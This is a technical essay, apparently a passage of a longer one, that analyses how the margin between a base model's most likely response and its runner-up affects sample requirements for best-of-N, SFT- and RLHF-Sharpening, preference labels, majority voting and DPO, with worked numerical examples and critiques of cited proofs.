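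Under the appendix definition with τ = 0.02, both leading responses in the running example are acceptable, so C_cov,τ is about 5, compared with a C_cov of 9.9. As before, best-of-N needs 15 draws instead of 30. Best-of-N still needs no margin, because once a batch contains an acceptable response, the selected response is at least as likely as that one and therefore also acceptable.

Theorem 4.1′ extends this to SFT-Sharpening, with the same bound as Theorem 4.1 except that C_cov,τ replaces C_cov. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.4, the number of responses per prompt falls from about 640 to about 320. The training procedure does not use τ, so for a given number of draws the bound holds for every tolerance at once.

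The saving can be much larger when many responses are nearly tied. In the earlier case of 1,000 almost equally likely responses, one draw is enough instead of about 3,000 if the responses all lie within 2% of each other. But a small tolerance helps little when responses differ by more than a few percent. For example, replacing a token of probability 0.5 with one of probability 0.4 lowers the response's probability by 20% if the rest of the response stays equally likely. A tolerance also does not help in the worst case, because the secret response in the construction behind Theorem 3.1 remains the only acceptable one even with τ = 1/2.

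### What the tolerance does for reward-based training

Theorem 4.2′ is the corresponding result for RLHF-Sharpening trained on pairs. It keeps a margin condition, but now the most likely response has to be at least 1 + γ times as likely as every response that is not acceptable. With L again standing for log(C_loss · |Π| / ρ), the bound is

share of prompts on which the model fails ≲ (1 / (γδ)) · ( √(C_conc · L³ / n) + β · log C_conc + τ )

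apart from smaller logarithms. More data shrink the first term and a smaller β shrinks the second, but τ/(γδ) remains. To keep it below ε, the tolerance must be at most of order γδε. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.4, and ignoring constants, this means that τ can be at most γ/50. A tolerance of 0.02 then requires a margin of about 1, so no response may have a probability between 50% and 98% of the maximum.

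The running example meets this requirement, because the most likely unacceptable response has a probability of only 0.001. Suppose we add a third response with probability 0.098, taken from the unlikely responses. This response falls just outside the tolerance, so the margin drops to about 0.03 and τ/(γδ) rises to about 1.6. The bound is then uninformative, since a share of prompts can never exceed 1. Near-ties at the edge of the tolerance now cause the problem that near-ties at the top caused before.

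The extra term comes from the proof's comparison model, which draws from the base model but discards unacceptable responses. In the running example, the comparison model gives the two leading responses almost equally often, so its expected self-reward is about 0.005 below the maximum. A trained model can make up for occasional bad responses by giving the argmax response more often than the comparison model does, and the proof adds τ to account for this.

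### Comparing with the argmax response itself

Using a different comparison model removes both the extra term and the margin. The argument relies on the paper's inequality for the reward difference, which holds for any comparison model, even one outside Π. The argument itself is not in the paper.

Take the model that gives only argmax responses, and assume that C_conc is at least C_cov. The reward gap then obeys the same bound as in the proof of Theorem 4.2, with one part that falls as 1/√n and another proportional to β. No response has a higher self-reward than the argmax response, so good responses can no longer offset bad ones. An unacceptable response has less than 1 − τ times the maximum probability, so it loses at least −log(1 − τ) in self-reward, which is at least τ. With this loss in place of log(1 + γ), averaging over prompts as before gives

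share of prompts on which the model fails ≤ reward gap / (τδ)

It is therefore enough to take β of order τδε / log C_conc and

n ≳ C_conc · L³ / (τ² δ² ε²)

The tolerance τ replaces the margin in this bound, which places no condition on the base model's near-ties. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.4, the factor 1/(τ²δ²ε²) is 6.25 million for τ = 0.02 and 10,000 for τ = 0.5, compared with 25 million in the original bound for the running example's margin of 0.01. A margin larger than the tolerance still helps, because the log-probability of every unacceptable response is then at least log(1 + γ) below the maximum.

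The drawback is that the base model must cover the exact argmax response, even though the trained model need not produce it. With 1,000 responses of nearly equal probability, C_cov stays near 1,000 although C_cov,τ is close to 1.

Theorem 4.2′ appears to need only the weaker coverage because it relies on a faulty lemma. Lemma 4.1′ bounds C_π for the power distribution π*_β by C_cov,τ / (1 − τ), which is 5.1 in the running example with τ = 0.02, but C_π is actually 8.2 at β = 0.0045. The proof compares probabilities raised to the power 1/β, so the factor 1/(1 − τ) should also be raised to that power, which makes the factor about 90 here. As β shrinks, π*_β concentrates on argmax responses and its C_π approaches C_cov. Since Π must contain π*_β, and C_conc must bound C_π for every model in Π, comparing with the exact argmax response often requires little extra coverage.

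The factor 1/τ² arises for the same reason as 1/γ² in Theorem 4.2, and it disappears in the same special case, where Π is finite, the log-probabilities are exact and the fit is perfect. In that case, if β is at most τ / log(2|Y|/δ), π*_β gives unacceptable responses a total probability of at most δ/2. The earlier argument that avoided the reward gap then applies with acceptable responses in place of argmax responses. About 16 · C_conc · log(|Π|/ρ) / (δ²ε²) pairs are enough, whatever the tolerance or the margin.

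### When near-ties are rare

Now return to the original definition, in which only argmax responses count, and let γ(x) be the margin on prompt x alone. As in classification, we can pick a threshold t and allow the model to fail on every prompt with γ(x) ≤ t. On the others, each failure costs at least δ · log(1 + t) in self-reward. Therefore,

share of prompts on which the model fails ≤ P(γ(x) ≤ t) + reward gap / (δ · log(1 + t))

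This already handles the earlier case of a million prompts with a margin of 1 on all but one of them and 0.01 on the last. A threshold just below 1 excludes only the last prompt. The bound on the number of draws then uses a margin of about 1 instead of 0.01, which makes the bound about 10,000 times smaller.

To get a general rate, we can borrow the Mammen–Tsybakov condition from classification and assume that

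P(γ(x) ≤ t) ≤ C · t^α for all t > 0

where C and α are positive constants. Huang and colleagues do not treat this case, but their bound on the reward gap is enough to derive a result.

Setting C · t^α = ε/2 allows half of the permitted failures to fall on near-ties and makes t of order ε^(1/α). Failures on the remaining prompts must also stay below ε/2, which requires a reward gap of order tδε, or

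δ · ε^((1 + α)/α)

The bound on the reward gap falls as 1/√n, so the number of draws must be of order

C_conc / ( δ² · ε^(2(1 + α)/α) )

apart from constants and logarithms. The penalty β must shrink in proportion to the permitted reward gap. When α is very large, near-ties almost never occur and the dependence on ε returns to 1/ε², as under a fixed margin. For α = 1 it is 1/ε⁴. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.4, the factor in front of C_conc is 2,500 in the limit of large α, 50,000 for α = 2 and one million for α = 1.

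The condition holds with α = 1 whenever the log-probability gap between the most likely response and the second most likely has a bounded density across prompts, which limits how many prompts can have gaps near zero. A larger α requires that density to vanish at zero.

Blaschzyk and Steinwart (2016) use a similar split in *Improved Classification Rates under Refined Margin Conditions* to analyse a classifier that divides the input space into cubes and takes a majority vote in each. They separate the cubes near the boundary between the two classes from those farther away, bound the excess risk on each part, and choose the width of the near region to balance the two bounds. Xu and Sun (2026) use a margin condition in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* to estimate where a model's predictions are informative.

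However, Blaschzyk and Steinwart bound only the excess risk, and mistakes near the boundary may add little to it. Sharpening counts a mistake on a near-tie as a full failure, so the derivation above has to treat all those prompts as failures. As with the tolerance, the extra draws can be avoided if the class is finite, the log-probabilities are exact and the fit is perfect. The threshold t then affects only β.

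### Faster rates under KL regularisation

Both derivations use a bound on the reward gap that falls as 1/√n, so coming within ξ of the best reward takes on the order of 1/ξ² draws. Recent work on KL-regularised learning obtains a rate of 1/ξ instead, when ξ measures the shortfall in the regularised objective. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) gives the first such result, to its authors' knowledge. In a contextual bandit, a learner sees a context (in sharpening, a prompt), chooses an action (a response) and receives a reward.

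The faster rate comes from the shape of the regularised objective near its maximum. If the learned reward is off by a small amount e, the resulting model's log-probabilities are off by about e/β, and its KL divergence from the optimum is of order (e/β)². The shortfall in the regularised objective is β times this divergence, or about e²/β. With n draws, regression makes e² shrink as 1/n, so the shortfall does too, and reaching a shortfall of ξ takes on the order of 1/(βξ) draws.

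Such a rate does not improve Theorem 4.2, where β is no larger than the required reward gap. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves that the slow rate also returns under weak regularisation when the two models in the KL divergence are swapped.

The last step in the proof of Theorem 4.3 could be improved more. The regularised shortfall there must be of order βεδ, so a fast rate would reduce the number of samples from order 1/(β²ε²δ²) to order 1/(β²εδ). With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.4, the part that depends on these two tolerances would fall from 2,500 to 50. The number of samples would still scale with 1/β², and therefore with 1/γ², because β is proportional to γ.

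Whether this improvement is available for data drawn from the base model depends on coverage. The bound in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* is of order

max{ D²/β², 1/(βξ) }

times the logarithm of the size of the reward class, where D measures the coverage of the base model and the range of the rewards is constant. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for $f$-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) weakens the coverage assumption to single-policy concentrability, under which the data need to cover only the optimal model. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) describes this condition as both necessary and sufficient for learning in this setting.

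For sharpening, the optimal model is π*_β, whose average coverage coefficient is at most C_cov. Good average coverage alone does not guarantee a 1/ε rate. Theorem 3.1 requires on the order of C_cov/ε² draws for base models whose margin is about 1, which rules out a general bound for RLHF-Sharpening of about C_cov/(β²εδ) draws, without the larger C_conc.

Huang and colleagues generalize the lower bound by replacing the average of 1/π_base(y*(x) | x) with the p-th root of the average of its p-th power, which gives more weight to poorly covered prompts. If this quantity is at most C, the minimum number of draws grows as C/ε^(1 + 1/p), apart from log |Π| and other logarithms. The exponent of 1/ε is 2 for p = 1 and 1.5 for p = 2, and it approaches 1 only as p grows and the quantity approaches its value on the worst-covered prompt. In the hard examples, the longest wait for the argmax response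 is of order C_cov/ε, so a bound proportional to that wait divided by ε is no better than C_cov/ε².

The range of the rewards is another obstacle. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for $f$-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* notes that the concentrability of the optimal model is at most e^(1/β) when rewards are bounded. At β = 0.0045 this limit exceeds 10^96, while the average coefficient of π*_β in the running example is 8.2. The range of log-probabilities also grows with response length, so a bound that treats the range as constant omits a factor that may be large.

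With exact log-probabilities, strong coverage can give the faster rate without any theory of KL regularisation. Suppose that no model in Π makes any response more than C_max times as likely as the base model does. In the earlier argument for finite classes with a perfect fit, the exceptional responses had a base-model probability of at most q on average. Each model in Π therefore gives them an average probability of at most C_max · q, where the weaker assumption gave √(C_conc · q). The rest of the argument is the same and leads to

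n ≥ 4 · C_max · log(|Π| / ρ) / (δε)

The margin still affects only the choice of β.

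## Margins when comparisons are noisy

Best-of-N selection needs no margin because exact log-probabilities always put the responses in the right order. Other scores contain errors, since a computer may round the log-probabilities, a separate model may approximate them, or people comparing two responses may sometimes prefer the worse one. If the error on a response is the same every time, the learner cannot reliably order responses whose scores differ by less than a certain amount, however many responses it draws. If the error varies at random, the learner can average it out, but the number of measurements it needs grows as 1/γ², where γ is the margin.

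### Errors in the scores used by best-of-N

Suppose that each score differs from the true log-probability by at most η. In the worst case, the argmax response scores η too low and the runner-up η too high. The runner-up can therefore match or beat the argmax response whenever

log(1 + γ) ≤ 2η

In the running example, log(1 + γ) is 0.00995, so an error of 0.005 in each score, or half a percent in each probability, is enough.

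Rounding alone can cause errors of this size. The 16-bit number format bfloat16, which is common in machine learning, stores numbers between 2 and 4 in steps of about 0.016, so it rounds the self-rewards of the two leading responses, −2.293 and −2.303, to the same number. Near −200, a plausible log-probability for a long response, the steps have size 1, and two responses can get the same score even when one is more than twice as likely as the other. A 32-bit format reduces the steps near −200 to about 0.000015.

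If the runner-up's score is always too high, the runner-up wins whenever it is in the batch. In the running example, best-of-30 would then return it 96% of the time, and more often with a larger batch.

Even so, the selected response cannot be much worse than the argmax response. If the batch contains the argmax response y* and selection returns ŷ, then ŷ has at least as high a score as y*. Each score is off by at most η, so

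π_base(ŷ | x) ≥ e^(−2η) · π_base(y* | x)

The selected response is therefore acceptable in the sense of the previous section, with a tolerance τ of 1 − e^(−2η). For η = 0.01, the tolerance is about 2%. The number of draws in Proposition C.1 stays the same, since the draws only have to ensure that the batch contains y*. The proof for SFT-Sharpening also works with acceptable responses in place of argmax responses, if Π contains the distribution of responses selected using the inaccurate scores. Guaranteeing that the selected response is the argmax requires a margin greater than e^(2η) − 1.

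Errors that vary between readings are easier to handle. Suppose each reading of a log-probability has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Ranking the two leading responses correctly with 95% confidence then takes about 550 readings of each. As in bandit problems, the number of readings grows as 1/γ² when the margin γ is small.

### Large errors on rare responses

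Limiting the error of every score is a strong assumption, because a learned score may be accurate on typical responses and badly wrong on a few rare ones. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures accuracy by the mean squared error v over responses drawn from the base model. The paper studies best-of-N with a reward model, a learned score that stands in for an unknown true reward.

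Rare errors do more harm as N grows. Suppose every score in the running example is exact except for one of the 799 unlikely responses, which scores 5 too high. Its score of −1.908 beats the leading response's −2.293. The mean squared error is only 0.001 · 25 = 0.025, because the base model rarely gives this response. The chance that best-of-N returns the leading response rises to 95% at N = 44, then falls to 74% at N = 300 and 37% at N = 1,000. A large enough batch almost always contains the overrated response.

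*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* reports a similar rise and fall in accuracy on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, with a publicly available reward model as the score. It also proves a limit that no method can avoid. For any method and any C from 16 up to the largest possible coverage coefficient, there are a true reward and a reward model with mean squared error v for which the method's expected true reward falls short by at least

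¼ · √(C · v)

The shortfall is relative to a comparison model π whose coverage coefficient C_π is at most C, and even unlimited draws do not reduce it. The expression has the same form as the Cauchy–Schwarz bound in the proof of Theorem 4.2, so that step cannot be improved, except possibly in its constant, when the reward is uncertain. The paper's algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, does not pick the highest-scoring draw but uses a form of rejection sampling that limits how far the result moves from the base model. Its guarantee does not get worse as N grows.

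These results concern the loss of reward, which can be small even if the method never returns the argmax response. A simple bound shows what the argmax response requires. Selection succeeds if the batch contains the argmax response and every score in the batch is off by less than half of log(1 + γ). By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often large errors can occur given their mean square, one draw violates the second requirement with probability at most 4v / log²(1 + γ). Over N draws,

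probability of failure ≤ (1 − p*)^N + 4 · N · v / log²(1 + γ)

The margin appears again in this bound, where it is squared. In the running example with N = 30, keeping the second term below 5% requires a root-mean-square error of at most 0.0002. The bound is cautious, but not extremely so, because an error of 0.005 on just the two leading responses can reverse their order while producing a root-mean-square error of only 0.0022.

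### Preference labels

Now suppose that the learner sees no scores at all, only which of two responses a judge prefers. The usual model of such labels is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry proposed in 1952. If r is the reward, the judge prefers y to y′ with probability

e^(r(y)) / (e^(r(y)) + e^(r(y′)))

Equal rewards give each response an even chance, and a large difference makes the outcome nearly certain. If the reward is log π_base, the exponentials turn back into probabilities. The judge then prefers the argmax response to a runner-up exactly at the margin with probability

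(1 + γ) / (2 + γ) ≈ 1/2 + γ/4

where the approximation holds for small margins. In the running example this is 0.101/0.201, or about 0.5025. One label is therefore almost a coin toss.

The learner can ask for n independent labels on the same pair and take the majority. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, shows that the majority is wrong with probability at most ρ once

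n ≥ 2 · (2 + γ)² · log(1/ρ) / γ²

The table applies this with ρ = 5%.

| Margin | Chance that the judge prefers the argmax response | Labels that guarantee 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 54 |
| 0.1 | 0.524 | 2,642 |
| 0.01 | 0.5025 | about 242,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.50025 | about 24 million |

With exact log-probabilities, one comparison settles each of these cases. With noisy comparisons, Hoeffding's inequality somewhat overstates the number of labels needed; a normal approximation gives about 109,000 for a margin of 0.01. But under any rule, the number of labels must grow as 1/γ². An information-theoretic argument shows that, at the same margin, any rule that identifies the better response with 95% confidence, whichever of the two it is, needs at least about 53,500 labels.

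If the pairs come from the base model, even more are needed. Only about 2% of them contain both leading responses, so collecting 242,000 direct comparisons takes about 12 million pairs. The earlier argument that removed γ from the number of draws in reward-based training also fails with comparison labels, because a model that slightly overrates the runner-up predicts almost the same labels as the correct model.

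The way the pairs are formed can change this. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* considers data in which the preferred response is the best of N draws. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) shows that the difference between the rewards such data imply for two responses grows linearly with N. The main term is

N · log(F(y) / F(y′))

where F(y) is the probability that a base-model draw scores no higher than y. The difference grows faster when the base model puts more probability between the two responses in the ranking.

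In the running example, F is 1 for the leading response and 0.899 for the runner-up, so the main term is 3.2 for N = 30. If each pair consists of the best of 30 draws and one separate draw as the rejected response, about 10% of pairs contain both the leading response and the runner-up, and 96% of those favour the leading response. Ten pairs, or about 310 draws, contain one such comparison on average. A smaller margin would hardly change these numbers, because the gap in F between the two responses equals the leading response's own probability. The approach still needs exact scores, but at an earlier step, to select the best of the 30 draws.

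### Majority voting

Sometimes the relevant probability can't be read from a single run of the model. In mathematics, for example, a model can reach the same final answer through a vast number of reasoning paths, and the answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all those paths. Self-consistency draws n responses, estimates each final answer's probability by counting how often it appears, and returns the most common one.

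Suppose the 801 responses of the running example are final answers. Each draw adds a vote for the leading answer with probability 0.101 and for the second with probability 0.100. After n draws, the lead has mean 0.001 · n and standard deviation about √(0.201 · n). The mean reaches 1.645 standard deviations, the value needed for 95% confidence, after about 544,000 draws, compared with the 30 draws needed for best-of-N with exact scores.

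Voting is closely related to the preference labels above, because among the draws that give one of the top two answers, the leading answer's share is 0.101/0.201, exactly its Bradley–Terry probability. These draws make up about a fifth of the total, or 109,000 of the 544,000, which matches the number of labels under the normal approximation.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, compare the two methods through the gap

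Δ = p(o*) − max over o ≠ o* of p(o)

where o* is the correct answer and p(o) is the probability of answer o summed over reasoning paths. They assume Δ > 0, so the correct answer is also the most likely one. Unlike the margin, Δ is a difference rather than a ratio. Their theorems give sufficient numbers of draws of 2 log(1/ρ)/Δ² for self-consistency and 2 log(1/ρ)/Δ for best-of-N. They also construct hard cases in which 1/Δ² and 1/Δ draws, respectively, fail with constant probability.

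The theorems for best-of-N assume a score that is highest only at the correct answer. The justification given is that p itself is such a score, but a learner cannot compute p exactly when many reasoning paths lead to each answer. If it estimated p by counting how often each answer appears in its samples, best-of-N would become a majority vote. The theorems therefore compare a learner that has an exact score with one that has none, and much of best-of-N's advantage comes from the score.

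The 1/Δ rate also understates that advantage in near-ties, because its proof uses only the fact that p(o*) is at least Δ. In the running example Δ is 0.001, so the theorem gives about 6,000 draws when 30 are enough. The worst case for self-consistency has two answers with probabilities (1 + Δ)/2 and (1 − Δ)/2, and best-of-N needs only about five draws there. In the worst case for best-of-N, the correct answer has probability close to Δ and all the others are extremely rare. Self-consistency also needs only on the order of 1/Δ draws in that case, because the correct answer wins once it has appeared a few times and the others at most once. The two rates therefore describe different worst cases, and the ratio between the numbers of draws the two methods need is not 1/Δ in either one.

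The proof for self-consistency also has a gap. It relies on a claim that observed frequencies approach the true probabilities at a rate that does not depend on the number of possible answers, which is false when there are many answers. With 1,000 equally likely answers and 100 draws, the frequencies and probabilities differ by a total of at least 1.8, but the claimed bound is 0.24 with 95% confidence. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the correct answer and each competitor in turn repairs the proof and keeps the 1/Δ² rate, so that 2 log(K/ρ)/Δ² draws suffice for K possible answers.

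*CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) removes the dependence on K. Its method certifies that an answer chosen in advance is the single most likely one, and keeps the chance of a false certificate below a set level ρ even if the user decides when to stop based on the votes. One part of the test works like a series of bets against the second most common answer. A balance starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1 + λ for each vote for the chosen answer and by 1 − λ for each vote for its rival. If the chosen answer is no more likely than a given rival, the balance cannot grow on average, so it rarely becomes large. The test requires a balance of at least 3/ρ. It also compares a lower limit on the chosen answer's probability with an upper limit on the probability of any answer not yet seen.

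For ρ = 5%, the required balance is 60. With the best possible λ, the running example takes about 1.6 million draws to reach it, roughly three times as many as a vote with a fixed number of draws. The extra draws are needed to allow stopping at any time and to protect against unseen rivals. Ota and colleagues stress that the certificate does not mean that the answer is correct.

They also prove that any such method needs, in the worst case, an average number of draws of at least order

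log(1/ρ) · (p/Δ² + 1/p)

where p is the probability of the chosen answer, at most 1/2. Writing Δ in terms of the margin turns this into

(log(1/ρ) / p) · ((1 + γ)²/γ² + 1)

The factor 1/p is the usual sample requirement for coverage, and voting multiplies it by roughly 1/γ² when the margin is small. When the margin is large, voting needs only a constant factor more samples than waiting for the answer to appear. The upper bound for CITE has 1/Δ² where the lower bound has p/Δ², so the two match up to logarithmic factors only if p is not too small.

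In practice, few users can make a million draws per question. *BARS* (2026) accepts limits on the number of draws and on the error among the questions it answers, and abstains when it cannot meet both. On the running example, it should abstain if limited to a few thousand draws, whereas an ordinary vote would return an answer little better than a guess between the top two.

A clear lead in the vote can also support the wrong answer. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) studies hard science questions on which voting lowers the accuracy of small models. It samples 64 responses from Qwen2.5-7B to each of 198 multiple-choice problems and records an answer-token margin for each response, which is the log-probability of the chosen option letter minus that of the most probable other letter. This margin was directly measurable for 12,344 of the 12,672 responses.

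The answer-token margin is conditional on the reasoning before the answer token, so it can be large even when the vote is close. If half of the reasoning paths lead firmly to A and the other half firmly to B, every response has a large answer-token margin, but the two answers are tied. Measuring confidence at the answer token therefore cannot replace counting votes.

### Margin conditions in preference learning

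Theories of preference learning include conditions that limit near-ties, much as in classification. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two arms and sees only which one wins. The gap is the better arm's chance of winning minus 1/2. Under the Bradley–Terry model with log-likelihoods as rewards, the gap between the argmax response and the runner-up is γ/(2(2 + γ)), and telling them apart again takes on the order of 1/γ² direct duels.

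Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, use a condition that allows some near-ties. They fit a reward to a fixed set of comparisons, then choose the response with the highest fitted reward on each prompt. The regret is the true reward of the best response minus that of the chosen one, averaged over prompts. Their condition requires, for every other response, that

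share of prompts on which the best response wins with probability at most 1/2 + t ≤ c · t^α

for every t between 0 and 1/2. (They write the exponent as α/(1 − α). Here α stands for the whole exponent, as in the earlier sections.) Under the Bradley–Terry model, a small reward gap of t raises the chance of winning by about t/4, so the condition also limits how often reward gaps are small.

Under this condition, Luo and colleagues bound the regret by a constant times the fitted reward's squared error raised to the power (1 + α)/(3 + α). Without it, the power is 1/3. For a squared error of 0.001, the bound is of order 0.1 without the condition and 0.03 with α = 1.

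The comparison may exaggerate the value of the margin. The notation for the norm suggests that the squared error is summed over responses and averaged over prompts. If so, the learner picks a wrong response only when its errors on that response and on the best one add up to at least the true reward gap, which is the regret on that prompt. The average regret is therefore at most √2 times the square root of the squared error, which gives a power of 1/2 without any margin condition.

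When near-ties are rare, splitting the prompts at a threshold t, as in the earlier arguments, further improves the exponent on the squared error in the bound. The same split also bounds the share of prompts on which the learner picks a wrong response, which is the bound needed for sharpening. The table lists the exponent in each bound.

| Condition | Regret, Luo and colleagues | Regret, direct argument | Share of wrong choices |
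|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/2 | no guarantee |
| α = 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Limit of large α | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As in classification, regret declines even without a margin condition, but the share of wrong choices need not.

Luo and colleagues combine their inequality with a bound on how well a deep network can fit the reward. For inputs of dimension d and a reward with smoothness s, the main term falls as N^(−s/(d + 2s)) with N comparisons, before the power above is applied. With d = 100 and s = 1, a million comparisons reduce that factor only to 0.87. Their bound on the sampling error also grows with the square root of the number of possible responses. Both problems limit the theorem's guarantees for language models, though the conclusion that clear preferences help does not depend on a deep network.

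### The reward margin of DPO

The literature on DPO uses the word margin for a different quantity. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, Im and Li (2024), in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, define the reward margin of a model π as

β · ( log(π(y_w | x) / π(y_l | x)) − log(π_base(y_w | x) / π_base(y_l | x)) )

with the base model as the reference. This is the difference between the implied rewards r_π(y_w | x) and r_π(y_l | x), and the DPO loss falls as it grows. Im and Li count a pair as correctly learned when the reward margin is positive.

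The margin in the sharpening theory is a fixed property of the base model, whereas the reward margin belongs to a labelled pair and changes during training. The reward margin starts at zero for every pair, whatever the base model's margin, because the trained model and the base model start out identical. It can be positive even when the rejected response is still more likely than the preferred one. For example, if training raises the preferred response's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 while the rejected response's stays at 0.1, the reward margin is positive, but the rejected response is still five times as likely.

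The two quantities are related at the optimum of RLHF-Sharpening, where the reward margin between the argmax response and the runner-up is exactly log(1 + γ) for every β.

Im and Li derive positive reward margins from assumptions about the data. They model human values as separate clusters of prompts and show that, after a limited amount of training, every training pair has a positive reward margin with high probability. They then bound the error on new prompts. For 10 values, their bound requires more than 875 samples per value, and this number grows logarithmically with the number of values. Because they assume separation between kinds of prompts, their result allows two responses to have nearly equal probability under the base model.

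A growing reward margin does not guarantee that the preferred response becomes more likely. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, trained two models on preferences between summaries. The log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected summaries both tended to rise with Mistral 7B, and both fell with Llama-3 8B. The difference between them grew in both cases, which is enough to lower the loss.

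The cause is that one training step changes both responses. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of their log-probabilities, the directions in which changing the weights raises each one fastest. A small DPO step changes the preferred response's log-probability by an amount proportional to

‖g_w‖² − ⟨g_w, g_l⟩

The preferred response becomes less likely if the two gradients overlap so much that their inner product exceeds ‖g_w‖². Yuan and colleagues show in simplified settings that the overlap increases when the responses share more tokens. Near-identical responses are thus a problem for this kind of loss even when the labels are perfectly reliable.

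Such a fall could defeat the purpose of sharpening. Suppose training on labels lowered the leading response in the running example from 0.101 to 0.05 and the runner-up from 0.100 to 0.001. The reward margin would rise from 0 to 3.9β, but the leading response would be further from the probability of 1/2 that guarantees success with greedy decoding. The squared loss of RLHF-Sharpening is less prone to this problem because it sets a target for each difference instead of always rewarding a larger one. It still uses only differences within pairs, so it needs enough different pairs to determine the rest of the distribution.

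Some methods are designed to enlarge these differences. SimPO, a variant of DPO, subtracts a constant from the difference between length-adjusted log-probabilities inside its loss, so a pair needs a larger difference to reach the same loss. This constant is also usually written γ, but the user chooses its value.

Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *RMO*, also filter the training pairs. They discard pairs whose margin is negative under the base model and falls further after a trial round of training, and they aim to keep fewer of the pairs whose margin remains small. Their printed formula for the second step does the reverse, presumably because of a sign error. An extra term in the loss then pushes up margins below the median. Across models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, they report an average gain of 5.2% in how often judges preferred the trained model's responses.

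In these steps, Ru and colleagues measure a pair's margin by log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x), without subtracting the reference model's difference. Under the base model, this equals log(1 + γ) when the pair consists of the argmax response and the runner-up. Filtering out small margins would therefore remove the pairs that compare those two responses directly. This may be sensible when the aim is to produce responses people like, since near-tied pairs have noisy labels and their responses differ little in reward. But it would also remove the most direct evidence for identifying the argmax response.

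## What is known about margins in language models

Huang and colleagues prove what follows from a given margin, but they don't measure the margin of any real model. Because language models build responses token by token, margins are probably small for long responses, and measurements of token probabilities support this.

### From tokens to whole responses

Consider two responses that first differ at some position, where one has token a and the other has token b. Let s be the text they share before that position. The probabilities of the shared tokens cancel, so the ratio of the two responses' probabilities is

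[π_base(a | x, s) / π_base(b | x, s)] · [probability of the rest after a / probability of the rest after b]

The second factor can differ from 1 even if the remaining tokens are the same in both responses, because they follow a different token.

Every other response first differs from the argmax response at some position. If the argmax response is unique, the margin on a prompt is therefore the smallest ratio of the argmax response's probability to another response's, minus 1, taken over all positions, replacement tokens and continuations. The margin is tiny if even one word can be replaced with almost no loss in the response's probability.

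Suppose the argmax response ends with "So the answer is 12", and that at the start of this sentence the model gives "So" a probability of 0.42 and "Thus" a probability of 0.40. If the rest of the sentence is equally likely after either word, the ratio is 1.05 and the margin is at most 0.05. If the rest is 4% more likely after "Thus", the ratio falls to 1.0096, about the same as in the running example. If it is 6% more likely, the response with "Thus" is more likely overall, and greedy decoding misses it by choosing "So". These ratios don't depend on how certain the model is that the answer is 12.

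Two responses can differ widely in probability even when the gap between their first tokens is small. In the earlier example where A has eleven continuations and B has only one, A is 1.22 times as likely as B, but the best response that starts with B is nine times as likely as the best one that starts with A.

Longer responses have more positions where a near-tie can occur. Suppose a response has 99 positions with an independent choice between two words, and the log-probability gaps at these positions are spread evenly between 0 and 2. The smallest gap is then 0.02 on average. The margin condition must also hold on every prompt, and over 10,000 such prompts the smallest gap would be about 0.000002. The even spread is arbitrary, but the smallest gap shrinks as positions and prompts are added whenever gaps close to zero are possible.

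Interchangeable words also reduce coverage. If a response involves 20 independent choices, each between two words with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, the margin is 0.22. But the argmax response has a probability of at most 0.55^20, or about 0.0000064, so it takes an average of at least about 156,000 draws to sample it once.

### Measured gaps between tokens

A model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token and converts these scores into probabilities. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities, so the gap between the top two logits is the token-level counterpart of log(1 + γ). Most measurements of this gap come from research into why greedy decoding, which should always give the same output for the same prompt, often does not.

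Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, the number of requests processed together. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length, gave differing outputs on over 90% of the MATH500 problems with bfloat16 and on 2.2% with 32-bit numbers. A histogram of the 32-bit probabilities shows that the top two tokens are often very close in reasoning models.

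In one of their examples, two runs chose different words after the same text. The first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Rounding probably produced the second run's tiny margin of 0.0002. In both runs, the logarithms of the ratios between the listed probabilities are close to multiples of 0.125, the step size of bfloat16 for numbers between 16 and 32. The top two logits therefore seem to have rounded to neighbouring numbers in the first run and to the same number in the second. The true gap in the second run could be several hundred times larger than 0.0002.

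The differences between runs arise because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that the order changes mainly with the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. In the company's tests with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a thousand identical requests produced 80 different outputs that were all the same for the first 102 tokens, according to the blog post *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*.

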